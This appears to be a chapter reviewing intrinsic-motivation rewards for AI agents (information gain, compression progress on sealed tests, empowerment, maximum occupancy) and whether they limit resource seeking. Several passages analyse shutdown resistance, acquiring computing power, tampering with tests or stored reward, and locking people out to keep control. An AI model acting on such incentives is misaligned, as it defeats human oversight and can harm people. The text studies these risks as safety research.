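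The agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Jumping into a deep pit, for example, might reveal what is at the bottom, which could be worth a bit or two of information, but the agent would lose everything it could have learned elsewhere. It also has little need to jump, because it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, as Orseau and colleagues prove. After dropping enough stones into the pit, it would know roughly what would happen if it jumped. However, the agent may still enter a trap it has no evidence of, such as a room whose door locks behind it.

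For an agent that earns reward only by observing, being switched off is much like falling into the pit, because it will never learn anything again. So the agent has an instrumental motive to keep running, even though survival is not part of its reward. The size of this motive is the amount of information it still expects to collect. If its prior has an entropy of 40 bits, it has at most 40 bits at stake at the start, and it might have a tenth of a bit once it is almost certain which world it is in.

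Whether the smaller stake makes the agent easier to switch off depends on what else it can earn. If information is its only reward and it loses nothing by resisting, it would resist just as reliably as before, because a tenth of a bit is better than zero. If resisting instead means giving up a task reward that the designers have made worth one bit, the agent would resist early in its life and give in later. Even this may not help when the supply of things to learn is unlimited, as with the coin, because a long enough extension of the agent's life is always worth more than one bit.

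This reasoning also assumes that the agent's predictions account for the possibility that it will stop receiving observations, which they might not. Leike and Hutter describe an agent of the older, surprise-seeking kind with two buttons. The first ends the environment 90 per cent of the time and otherwise reveals which of two worlds the agent is in. The second ends the environment half the time and reveals nothing. If the formula for the agent's reward uses its probabilities directly, the agent prefers the second button, because the formula wrongly counts uncertainty about whether the environment will end as something worth learning.

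This can be fixed by rescaling the probabilities so that those of the possible observations always add up to 1. The informative button then scores a full bit and the other scores zero, so the agent presses the informative one. But rescaling builds in the assumption that another observation will always arrive, so the agent accepts a 90 per cent chance of ending everything without counting that against its choice. A reward for knowledge gives an agent a reason to survive only if its model of the world includes the possibility that the agent will stop existing.

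### A fixed, hidden test

Nobody could build the knowledge-seeking agent, because it would need a probability for every possible world. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, preprint, June 2026) derives a ceiling on total learning reward for agents that learn in more ordinary ways. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people try to maximise it. A "sealed audit" is a test that the agent cannot choose, change or look at.

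The agent can train on any data it chooses. After each round of training, the system calculates the agent's loss, a penalty for poor predictions, on the fixed test set. The usual penalty is log-loss, which is log(1/p) when the model gave the correct answer a probability of *p*, so it is largest for confident mistakes. The agent's reward is the loss before training minus the loss after it.

Suppose the loss starts at 5 and successive rounds of training take it to 4, 4.5 and 3. The rewards are 1, −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2. The total is just the first loss minus the last, because every loss in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and so cancels out. In general,

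r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = L₀ − L_T

where L₀ is the loss at the start and L_T the loss after *T* rounds. If the loss can never fall below some minimum, the total can never exceed L₀ minus that minimum, however long the agent trains. Mittal and Gupta verified the core of the argument with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Noise in the test data determines the minimum loss. Suppose the test consists of fair coin flips and the model initially gives heads a probability of 90 per cent. Its average loss is about 1.74 bits per flip. The best possible model gives heads 50 per cent and has an average loss of exactly one bit. Once the agent's model reaches 50 per cent, the agent has earned about 0.74 bits of reward in total and can earn nothing more by studying coins.

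A real test has a limited number of questions, so a model's loss on it can be lower than its loss on the full range of questions the test was sampled from. Mittal and Gupta use Δ for the largest gap between these two losses, over all the models the agent could become. They prove that the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, one Δ for the first model and one for the last, no matter how many rounds lie between them. In their measurements, the gap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, as the theory predicts, so a test four times as long would have about half the gap.

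### How the guarantee fails

Replacing every negative reward with zero, which a designer might do to avoid punishing an agent for getting worse, removes the ceiling on total reward. The agent can let its loss rise from 2 to 3 without penalty, receive a reward of 1 for bringing it back down to 2, and repeat this forever. When Mittal and Gupta made a model cycle in this way, the total was about −0.07 with negative rewards included, consistent with the model's slight decline, and about 1.42 with them set to zero.

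The knowledge-seeking agent's rewards are never negative either, but it cannot run this cycle deliberately, because it keeps its entire history and updating by Bayes' rule never discards evidence. A physical machine that could erase part of its memory might be able to run the cycle if its designers rewarded it separately for each piece of information it gained.

The ceiling also disappears if the system scores the agent on data that the agent chose. In the experiments, scoring the agent on its own data stream gave a total between 29 and 30, about 40 times its real progress of 0.72 to 0.74 on the hidden test. When the researchers made the stream even more biased, performance on the hidden test got slightly worse.

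Schmidhuber's compression agent and the AIBO on its play mat, discussed earlier, both measure progress on their own experience rather than on a fixed test. Schmidhuber compares the old and new compressors on the same history, which is fair for a single step. But the history grows between steps, so the losses do not cancel when the rewards are added up, and nothing limits the total. An agent with an encryption device can exploit this by creating new encrypted streams. Doing so would bring no reward on a fixed test, because the test could not include streams the agent created later.

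Memorising the test is a different kind of failure. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test of 24 questions, it appeared to improve by 2.39 while its performance on fresh questions got worse by 1.50. A learner can also inflate its apparent progress without seeing the questions. In another experiment, an attacker saw only its own scores on a test of 200 questions. After 8,000 attempts, its apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24, about twice the threshold of 1.64 that the researchers had calculated from 2Δ. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores before releasing them stopped it, as did using a test that was large enough relative to the number of attempts. If a model has enough capacity to memorise the whole test, Δ is so large that the theorem gives no useful guarantee about real learning.

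Even so, the total reward from a memorised test is bounded. The losses on those 24 questions still cancel, and the model can earn no more reward once it knows all the answers. Memorising teaches the model the wrong thing, but for satiability it is the least serious of these failures.

### How well the reward works

Mittal and Gupta tested whether their reward, which runs out, still makes agents learn. They used puzzles in which a model has to transform one coloured grid into another. Twenty-four families of puzzle had a rule to learn, and eight were pure noise. A scheduling algorithm repeatedly chose which family the model should train on next, and the researchers varied only the reward that guided it. They ran each version for 5,000 steps with 20 random seeds, then measured how accurately the model filled in the active cells of grids in the hidden test.

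The experiment compared several alternatives. Random network distillation rewards the model for inputs on which it fails to predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated network, which tends to happen with unfamiliar inputs. The intrinsic curiosity module also rewards prediction error, but on features that a second model learns. Uniform sampling uses no reward and picks families at random. For reference, an "oracle" was given the identities of the noise families and avoided them.

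| What guided training | Accuracy | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.391 | 0 |
| Progress on the hidden test | 0.387 | 0.219 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 0.250 |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 0.251 |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 0.347 | 0.179 |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 0.504 |

The agent trained on prediction error spent half its training on noise and did worse than the agent with the new reward in all 20 runs. The new reward's advantage over uniform sampling was only 1.1 percentage points, although it needs a hidden test and a loss calculation after every round. It also reduced the time spent on noise only slightly. Uniform sampling puts a quarter of the training into noise, because eight of the 32 families are noise, and the new reward lowered this to 22 per cent.

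Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the new reward's lead in accuracy is narrow, but even the oracle beat uniform sampling by only 1.5 points. The new reward therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain. A setting with far more noise might separate the methods better.

The experiment also provides little evidence about what an agent does as it approaches the ceiling. The scheduler could choose among 32 puzzle families, but it could not get a bigger model, a longer run or access to the test.

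### What more resources can buy

Extra resources cannot raise either ceiling. The knowledge-seeking agent's ceiling depends only on its prior, and the ceiling on test progress depends only on the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. But resources can bring the agent closer to its ceiling and speed up its progress, and speed matters to any agent that discounts future reward. An agent with 40 bits to learn and a sensor that delivers one bit per step needs at least 40 steps. With an eight-bit sensor, it might need only five. If some of the 40 bits concern a distant star, the agent will never get them without a telescope.

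Computing power also helps. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can find a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy by repeatedly revising its answer until it stops changing, although their method doesn't show when that has happened. A faster machine can make more revisions before it has to act.

How much a bounded reward encourages acquisition depends on how quickly resources close the gap between the agent's current loss and the lowest possible loss. Suppose an agent's loss on the hidden test is 2, the lowest possible loss is 1, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the gap. The first tenfold increase adds 0.5 to the agent's total reward, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. The agent would therefore need a thousand times its original computing power to collect seven-eighths of the remaining reward. If it had no other reward and the hardware were free, it would still have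 an incentive to acquire the next tenfold increase. A bounded total does not make the reward resource-satiable in practice, because the agent could acquire most of the computers in the country before further gains became negligible.

The agent might also earn more reward by changing the test. Suppose its loss began at 5, noise prevents the loss from falling below 1, and the agent has already reduced it to 1.1. It has collected 3.9 in reward and can earn only another 0.1 by learning. If it could replace the questions with ones it can answer perfectly, its loss would fall to zero and it would earn 1.1, eleven times as much. The relative advantage of tampering grows as the loss approaches 1.

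If a system computes reward by subtracting each recorded loss from the one before, this kind of tampering earns reward only once, because the loss cannot go below zero. If it instead scores the old and new models on whatever test is currently loaded, the agent could load a list of random answers, earn reward for memorising it, and then load another list. This is the same failure as scoring the agent on data it chose, and it makes the total reward unlimited again. Mittal and Gupta's theorem assumes that the agent cannot alter the test, and they describe their result as a condition on measurement rather than a guarantee of safety.

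The knowledge-seeking agent has no external test to alter, and it would gain nothing by deceiving itself. If it covered its camera with a picture it had painted, it would learn nothing, because it would already know what the camera was going to show. But this protection holds only for the agent as mathematically defined. A machine built to approximate the agent would have to store its reward as a number, and if its designers trained it to make that number large, it could have a reason to find where the number was stored and change it directly.

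## Empowerment: agents rewarded for control over their surroundings

Empowerment can still reward an agent that has nothing left to learn. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they still would after learning how it works.

The measure comes from an earlier paper with the same title, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single quantity that would cover the sugar around a bacterium, the status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. In each case, having more means having more options, and their advice to an agent is "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Similarly, in the board game Othello, the player with more available moves is usually better off.

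### Actions as messages

The formula comes from information theory, which studies how much information a sender can get through to a receiver. The capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line, is the largest number of bits per second that it can carry reliably. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent as both the sender and the receiver, since it sends with its actuators and receives with its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from the actuators, through the world, to the sensors.

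Suppose the agent looks *n* steps ahead. Its empowerment is

E = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) · p(s | a) · log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

where

- *a* is a sequence of *n* actions, and *s* is what the agent observes at the end of it
- p(s | a) is the chance of observing *s* after carrying out *a*, which depends on the world and the agent's body
- p(a) is the probability with which the agent might choose each sequence
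- p(s) is the overall chance of observing *s*, averaged over those choices.

The sum runs over every pair of *a* and *s*. It equals the mutual information between actions and observation, which is the number of bits we learn about the agent's actions from the observation. "Max" means that we choose the probabilities p(a) that make this number largest.

If a single switch always works a lamp, empowerment is highest when "on" and "off" each have a probability of 1/2. Each observation then has p(s | a) = 1 and p(s) = 1/2, so log₂[p(s | a) / p(s)] = 1 and the switch provides one bit. If a fault makes the lamp do the opposite of what the switch is set to 10 per cent of the time, the switch provides only about 0.53 bits. A hundred buttons that all lead to the same observation provide zero bits. A noisy TV also provides zero bits, because nothing the agent does affects the static.

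Control adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can perceive its effects. A neurosurgeon might know that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never notices any effect, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The formula measures what the agent could do, so an agent rewarded for empowerment favours actions that lead to situations where its empowerment is high.

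### Two upper limits

An observation cannot reveal more about the agent's actions than there was to know about them. With *k* possible actions at each step, there are *k*ⁿ sequences, so

E ≤ n · log₂ k

The observation also cannot carry more information than the sensors can distinguish, so

E ≤ log₂ (number of distinguishable observations)

An agent that makes three presses on a remote control with four buttons can produce 64 sequences, so its empowerment is at most six bits. If the display can show only 16 different things, the limit falls to four bits.

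Klyubin and colleagues reached the sensor limit in a simulation. An agent on a large grid had a sensor with 16 states, which reported the rough direction of a signal. An evolutionary algorithm chose up to ten movements for the agent to maximize its four-step empowerment, with a tiny penalty to discourage unnecessary movements. Near the signal, four movements were enough to reach the limit of four bits. Farther away, the agent could not move far enough around the signal in four steps to change the signal's direction much, so its empowerment was only 2.8 bits. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, the agent reached four bits at every location they tried, again with only four movements.

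For this agent, movement is resource-satiable as long as the sensor is fixed, because a fifth movement or a faster engine would not increase its empowerment. But Klyubin and colleagues list two ways for an agent to raise its empowerment. It can go somewhere it has more influence, or it can modify its sensors and actuators. When they let the algorithm design the sensor, with up to 20 sampling points, empowerment near the signal reached log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, which was the limit set by the largest sensor they permitted.

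### A room with eight switches

In a simple example, an agent is in a room with eight switches and eight lamps. Each switch controls the lamp above it, but the agent considers it equally likely that "up" turns that lamp on or off. The agent can set all eight switches at once and see all eight lamps.

The room can be wired in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so the agent has eight bits to learn. Once it sets the switches and looks at the lamps, it knows the wiring. An agent rewarded for information gain receives eight bits of reward for this and nothing afterwards.

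Each of the agent's 256 settings produces a different pattern of lamps, so its empowerment is log₂ 256, or eight bits. This value is the same on the thousandth step as on the first. Suppose someone installs eight more switches and lamps of the same kind.

| Reward | 8 switches | 16 switches | Gain from the extra eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, whole life | 8 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits |
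| Empowerment, each step | 8 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Empowerment, 1,000 steps | 8,000 bits | 16,000 bits | 8,000 bits |

If acquiring the new switches requires giving up reward equivalent to 100 bits, the agent rewarded for information should not acquire them. The agent rewarded for empowerment should acquire them if it expects to use the room for at least 13 more steps.

So empowerment does not fade in this room, and its undiscounted total grows for as long as the agent lives. It is not resource-satiable either, since a third set of switches would add as much as the second. Discounting would make the total finite, but the agent would still gain from more switches. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second set would add about 293 bits even if it arrived after 100 steps.

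The table uses the agent's true empowerment. An agent that computes its own empowerment may underestimate it because of what it doesn't know. Before it tries the switches, it considers every pattern of lamps equally likely whatever it does, so its estimate is zero. After one try, its estimate is eight bits. An agent rewarded for this estimate therefore has an instrumental motive to learn the wiring, and its reward doesn't fall when there is no more wiring to learn.

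### Why independent tools add up

Because the formula takes a logarithm, it might seem that empowerment should have strongly diminishing returns. It does if we count outcomes. Going from 256 outcomes to 512 adds one bit, and so does going from a million to two million. But each new switch doubles the number of outcomes, since every old pattern can now occur with the new lamp on or off. With *m* independent switches, there are 2^m patterns, and

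log₂ 2^m = m

Two sets of 256 outcomes give 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations, and the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, giving 8 + 8 = 16 bits. A single dial with 256 positions also provides eight bits, but it would need 65,536 positions, 256 times as many, to provide 16.

The sum holds only if the tools are independent and the agent can see their separate effects. Eight extra switches connected to the old lamps would add nothing. The agent must also be able to use the tools in the time available. If it could flip at most one switch per step and looked only one step ahead, eight switches would give it nine options, or 3.2 bits, and 16 would give it 17 options, or 4.1 bits. The second eight switches would therefore add about 0.9 bits, compared with 8 bits for an agent that could flip all 16 in one step.

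In their 2005 companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv study an agent that walks on an endless grid and knows its position. At each step it can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. In *n* steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so with five steps it can reach 61 cells and has 5.9 bits of empowerment. With 50 steps it could reach 5,101 cells, but its empowerment would rise only to 12.3 bits. Giving the five-step agent a second body that it could steer independently would raise its empowerment to 11.9 bits. Extra distance therefore brings diminishing returns, while each additional independent body adds the same 5.9 bits.

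Objects that the agent can manipulate also raise empowerment. When Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid that the agent could see and push, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.8 bits, because the agent could choose the box's final position as well as its own. An immovable box lowered empowerment slightly by blocking the way. A movable box that the agent could not see made no difference. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) state more generally that empowerment in a uniform grid grows only with the logarithm of how far ahead the agent looks, but jumps when something the agent can manipulate comes within reach.

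Greater strength and precision can raise empowerment, as greater distance can. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an agent with continuous actions can raise its empowerment by making those actions larger. Doubling their range adds roughly one bit. Without noise, empowerment could be infinite, because the agent could encode an endless message in the decimal places of a single movement. Belikov suggests limiting the range of actions and adding noise, which makes the reward finite for each actuator but does not limit the number of actuators.

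### Agents that rebuild a block world

Somebody else installed the switches in the switch room. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) tested whether an agent would alter its surroundings for itself, using a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the computer game *Minecraft*.

On each turn, the agent had 12 options. It could move in four directions, pick up or place a block in any of six neighbouring positions, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could carry only one block at a time. Blocks stayed in place without support, but agents fell.

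The agent looked 15 steps ahead, which allows about 15 quadrillion sequences of actions, so it sampled them. For each available action, it simulated the result, tried 1,000 random sequences from there and counted how many different positions it ended up in. It then chose the action with the highest count. The agent had an exact model of its world, so it had nothing to learn, and a reward for information gain would have been zero from the first turn.

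The first experiment used a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the bottom five levels. Salge and colleagues ran it for 1,000 turns with three kinds of body.

- The climbing agent could step up one block at a time. It usually dug down and used the earth to build staircases, which let it move quickly between the bottom of its pit and the top of the world.
- The flying agent could move up and down freely. It dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only in its way. It often left the corners standing.
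- The non-climbing agent usually stayed where it was. If it dug a hole and went down, it could not get out again.

The same reward therefore led one agent to build with earth and another to remove it. When the researchers put a different body into a finished world, it usually had less empowerment than the body of the agent that had shaped that world. The exception was the non-climbing agent's world, where both of the other bodies would have had more empowerment than its own.

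The climbing agent's empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which it mostly stayed at the top of its staircase. Its reward was still high, but there was little left to gain. The world had only 72 positions, and Salge and colleagues counted only where the agent ended up, so its empowerment could not exceed log₂ 72, or 6.2 bits. They suggest that sensors for nearby blocks could give an agent reasons to build many other structures. Each arrangement of blocks it could produce and sense would then count as a separate outcome, and the limit set by its 15 actions is much higher, at about 54 bits.

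### Lava

Salge and colleagues then added lava, which killed any agent next to it. A dead agent stays in the same place whatever it tries to do, so it has one possible outcome and zero empowerment. The researchers gave no separate penalty for dying.

In one world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the land. Nearly all the agents built a bridge almost immediately. Typically, the agent picked up a block at a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. It could do this by choosing the best next action, without planning the whole bridge, because carrying a block increased the number of places it could reach within 15 steps, and placing the block over the lava increased that number again.

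In another world, lava spread from the opposite corner every five turns. At first the agents mostly ignored it as they moved about and rearranged blocks, because it cut off only a few positions. When it came closer, they usually did one of three things. Most often, the agent put down a block at the level of the lava and stood on this island, which kept it alive but sometimes left it with nothing to do. Other agents dug a hole, covered it and excavated tunnels, avoiding breaking the ceiling. A third group stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials, but those in tunnels ended up with more options than those on islands.

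All the agents in this world had the same body and starting position, so the differences came from the random sampling. The results show that a reward for control can produce construction and self-preservation without a designer specifying either. They are less informative about hoarding, because the agents could carry only one block and extra earth was often a hindrance. They also don't show how an agent would behave in a large world that it had to learn about while acting in it.

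### Other agents

Other agents can reduce the reward. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, another 2013 paper by Salge, Glackin and Polani, reports that interacting with an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict lowers empowerment. In their simulations, agents that maximised empowerment avoided collisions with each other without having learned any social rules.

Suppose a person in the switch room reverses each lamp independently with a probability of 10 per cent. The agent's empowerment falls from eight bits to about 4.2. The agent could recover the missing 3.8 bits by moving to an empty room, by learning to predict the person if their behaviour follows a pattern, or by locking the person out. Under the formula, the agent has reason to prefer the peaceful options only where they leave it with more control.

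Predictable company can make an agent more powerful. Belikov describes two agents that take turns sending messages. If one always answers in a predictable way, the other can choose what it will hear next, which gives it as many bits as its choice of messages allows. By the same reasoning, a person who reliably followed orders would work like an extra actuator. Belikov notes that agents could also earn the reward by exchanging arbitrary messages that accomplish nothing. (He separately lists rewards for increasing another agent's control, which would encourage quite different behaviour.)

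### The controllable toy

An agent rewarded for empowerment may spend all its time on one toy. Belikov's example is a switch with many settings, which is easy to operate and gives immediate, predictable results. He compares its appeal to that of computer games. This resembles the noisy TV problem, except that the agent stays because the toy responds perfectly to its actions, while the TV does not respond to them at all.

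An agent absorbed in a toy like this would still gain from a bigger one, so it may not stay harmless. Imagine an agent that can write any pattern to a disk and then observe the whole contents. If it writes 100 million bytes per second and looks ten seconds ahead, the disk gives it up to eight billion bits of empowerment. A second disk that it could write to at the same time would double this. Unlike Schmidhuber's agent, it would not need to build an encryption device, because a blank disk is enough. If the agent could buy equipment, it would have a reason to keep buying more, though it could settle for what it had if its equipment were fixed.

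Belikov thinks the toy problem probably can't be solved by changing the agent alone, and he proposes changing its environment. Every action could use energy, and when the agent ran low, its movements would become noisy or some of its actions would become unavailable. This would lower its empowerment, so it would have to leave the toy from time to time to recharge. Other agents could also interrupt it, compete for the toy or change the surroundings so that the toy stopped working.

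These remedies might produce the more interesting behaviour Belikov wants, but they would not make the agent easier to satisfy. An agent that needs energy to keep playing has an instrumental motive to acquire it and, if it can, to stockpile it. Competition gives the agent a reason to defend the toy. Belikov also points out that other agents may not interrupt it at all. They might behave too predictably to get in the way, or divide up the toys and leave each other alone.

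### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

So far, a designer has had to choose empowerment as the reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideal reward-maximising agent would maximise empowerment even if the designer had not chosen it. If they are right, the designer's choice of reward would hardly matter, because a sufficiently capable agent would seek control as part of acting optimally.

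Hayashi and Takahashi's argument concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement-learning agent. Like the knowledge-seeking agent, AIXI considers every world that a computer could simulate, but it maximises an ordinary external reward. No real machine could run it. A related design, Self-AIXI, avoids searching through every possible future by predicting its own actions from a mixture of candidate policies. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the difference between this mixture and the optimal policy.

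They measure the difference by its divergence, *D*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. They then relate it to "variational empowerment", an approximation that engineers use because true empowerment is hard to compute. Their equation amounts to

V = I − D

where *V* is variational empowerment and *I* is true empowerment. As the agent learns, its policy approaches the optimal one and *D* falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that *V* reaches its maximum, and therefore that universal AI maximises empowerment.

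The conclusion doesn't follow. When *D* falls to zero, *V* rises until it equals *I*, but *I* need not rise. Similarly, calibrating a bathroom scale can raise its reading to a person's true weight without making the person heavier. The maximum in Hayashi and Takahashi's equation is over the distribution that the agent uses as an approximation, not over the situations the agent could put itself in.

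For example, suppose AIXI can enter one of two rooms and must stay there. The first gives a reward of one point per step, but the agent's actions there have no effect. The second contains the eight switches and gives no reward. Once AIXI knows this, it will choose the first room. If Self-AIXI learns to do the same, *D* is zero and the approximation is perfect. *V* and *I* are also zero, although the agent could have had eight bits in the second room.

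Belikov's analysis of a similar approximation separates these steps. The estimate cannot exceed the information that the agent's actions currently carry to its observations, and that information cannot exceed the agent's empowerment. Improving the approximation closes the first gap. Closing the second would require the agent to choose its actions with the probabilities that carry the most information, which a reward-maximising agent usually has no reason to do. If it always takes the single best action, that action carries no information, because it was certain in advance. Closing both gaps would not change the agent's situation, and its empowerment there could still be low.

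Earlier steps in the argument also have problems. Hayashi and Takahashi use the agent's policy, which determines what it does next, in place of a guess about which actions led to an outcome. These differ in the switch room, where anyone who knows the wiring can work out from the lamps how the agent set the switches, but not how it should set them next. Hayashi and Takahashi also rely on a proof that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches the best possible, but this alone doesn't force *D* to zero, because two policies can earn the same reward by doing different things.

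Hayashi and Takahashi's weaker claim still holds: an agent could seek power for its own sake, and not only to secure some other reward. This is true of any agent whose designers reward it for empowerment, and it does not depend on a theorem about AIXI. If two regions offered the same task reward, such an agent would choose the one where it had more control.

They extend the warning to an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity, but they treat reducing uncertainty and keeping options open as a single drive. The two are distinct in the switch room, where the agent keeps its eight bits of control after it has no uncertainty left about the wiring.

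## Novelty, information gain and empowerment compared in simulations and in people

Several research groups have put agents with different rewards into the same simulated worlds, so we can check whether agents whose rewards fade behave differently from agents whose rewards last. Psychologists have also looked for signs of the same motives in people.

### Lava and ice

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) used a small grid world in which an agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. Walls blocked the agent, ice made it slip unpredictably, and lava killed it, ending the episode. The agent started in a corner and had to get through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the map.

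The researchers compared three basic rewards. The novelty reward was larger for places the agent had visited less often. Information gain measured how much the agent's predictions changed, and empowerment measured how much control the agent had one step ahead. They also tried combining information gain and empowerment.

The first agent kept a table of what had happened after each action in each position. As the table filled, the information gain from ordinary floor fell, because the agent could predict what would happen there. The ice continued to attract it. Estimated empowerment rose on ordinary floor as the agent learned what its actions did, and stayed low on the ice, where it had little control.

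Mantiuk and colleagues ran each version five times for 10,000 steps. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most places, but it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and often slipped into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the map and made more discoveries per death.

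The empowerment agent, whose reward lasts, was the one that stayed put. This makes sense because one-step empowerment with three actions cannot exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and a safe patch of floor already provides that much. Nothing beyond the lava could have given the agent more control, because the map contained no tools and the agent looked only one step ahead.

The second agent was DreamerV3, a program that learns its own model of the world from images. When rewarded for empowerment, it explored its whole starting room but still did not get through the gap. Mantiuk and colleagues then put it in simpler worlds that were either predictable or random. It settled in a "comfort zone" well away from walls and lava in the predictable worlds, but roamed continuously in the random ones to keep its influence over what happened next. An empowerment reward can therefore make an agent stay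 in one area or leave it, depending on whether staying lets it keep control.

DreamerV3 did badly with information gain in a harmless but random world, where it fixated on walls that moved unpredictably. This version of information gain compares what the agent expected to see with what it concluded after looking. If a wall is equally likely to move to any of four places, seeing where it went provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits, however well the agent understands the odds. The agent can therefore keep getting this reward forever by learning where the wall is now. Information gain fades only if it measures what the agent learns about the rules of its world, not just about the wall's latest position.

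### Once the agent knows its world

During learning, it is hard to tell whether a reward is fading or has dipped because the agent moved somewhere less rewarding. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, avoided this problem by running their simulations under two conditions. In the first, agents began with no knowledge of their world and built a model of it. In the second, they had a perfect model from the start. The second condition directly tests whether a reward fades, because any reward that remains cannot depend on having something left to learn.

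The researchers, who work at EPFL in Lausanne and Helmholtz Munich, generated 50 worlds with 100 locations each. Every world had corridors and four rooms:

- a "sink" that was easy to enter and hard to leave
- a "source" with 50 extra one-way exits to other parts of the world
- a "stochastic" room in which actions had random results
- a neutral room with no special features.

Agents spent 10,000 steps in each world. With a perfect model, the reward for information gain was always zero, by definition. An agent rewarded for surprise, or observations it considered unlikely, preferred the stochastic room, where results stayed unpredictable even though it knew the odds. An agent rewarded for empowerment spent most of its time in the source room. An ordinary location inside a room has four exits, which give two bits of control. Locations in the source room have about three extra exits on average,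 and seven exits give 2.8 bits.

During learning, by contrast, the agent rewarded for empowerment had usually stayed in the sink. It estimated its control from its own model, so places it hadn't explored seemed to offer none. Gruaz and colleagues call this "naive" empowerment and point out that most earlier work gave agents an accurate model. An agent of this kind might look unambitious until it learns, or somebody tells it, where the exits are.

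The agent rewarded for information gain kept moving after its reward ran out. It chose actions at random because they all had the same value. Agents that move at random in these worlds spend most of their time in the sink because it is hard to leave. The random movement came from the researchers' rule for choosing actions, and an agent that broke ties by staying still would have rested.

Information gain fades quickly under the paper's formula. In a world with 100 locations, the first try of a reliable action yields about 0.93 bits, the second 0.08 and the tenth less than 0.001. The gain measures how much each try changes the agent's predictions, and once the agent has tried an action several times, one more result hardly changes them.

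The novelty reward in this study does not fade. It is the negative logarithm of the share of its time that the agent has spent in a location. If the agent visits all 100 locations equally often, every visit earns log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, even after thousands of visits to each. The square-root bonus described earlier does fade, because it depends on the number of visits rather than their share. Doubling the number of locations would add one bit per step, so the agent would always gain from a larger world, but each extra bit would require twice as many new locations as the last.

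Gruaz and colleagues also calculated all the rewards along the path of a randomly moving agent and measured how closely they rose and fell together. During learning, information gain and surprise had a correlation of at least 0.87. Both were high when the agent took an unfamiliar action and low when it took a familiar, reliable one. Empowerment was negatively correlated with every other reward. When the agent has a perfect model, the correlation between information gain and surprise is undefined, because information gain is zero at every step and so never varies.

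Someone who looked only at the reward signals during learning could therefore easily mistake surprise for information gain, even though information gain runs out and surprise never does in a world with some randomness. Watching where the agents went would have helped distinguish the two, since the agent rewarded for surprise spent more and more time in the stochastic room.

A reward that fades can be a disadvantage if the world changes later. In another test, agents explored for 2,000 steps before a valuable item appeared at a random location. When the researchers announced the location, agents rewarded for information gain reached the item fastest, because they had the most accurate maps. Without an announcement, agents rewarded for novelty did best, because they were still visiting every part of the world.

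### The maximum occupancy principle

The idea that animals drink in order to keep moving and exploring, which came up earlier, also has a mathematical form. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, call this the maximum occupancy principle. Their agent tries to make its future sequence of actions and situations as varied as possible. Its reward at each step is

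r = −α · log π(a | s) − β · log p(s′ | s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy picks action *a* in situation *s*, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation *s′* follows. The designer chooses the weights α and β. Since unlikely events have large negative logarithms, the agent earns more for doing something it rarely does in that situation, and for reaching a situation that rarely follows.

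Suppose both weights are 1 and we use logarithms to base 2. An agent that chooses evenly among eight moves earns three bits for its choice, and if the move triggers a fair coin flip, the agent earns one more bit for the result. It earns these four bits every time, however familiar the situation becomes, because the formula does not count past visits or measure what the agent has learned. But if the agent always picks the same move, that move has a probability of 1 and the first term, which rewards the choice, is zero.

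As with empowerment, death ends the reward, so the agent has a reason to stay alive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested how such an agent treats food in a world with four rooms and a food source in each. The agent had nine options per step, including standing still. Each step used one unit of energy, a visit to a food source added ten, and the agent could store at most 100. The agent was rewarded only for variety in its actions (α = 1, β = 0), not for eating. During runs of 50,000 steps, it visited the food when it needed to and ranged widely over the rooms.

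Food is resource-satiable for this agent because the agent can store at most 100 units. More floor space would not help much either, since an agent with nine options can earn at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits per step. But a second body with nine options of its own would double that limit, just as a second set of switches doubles empowerment.

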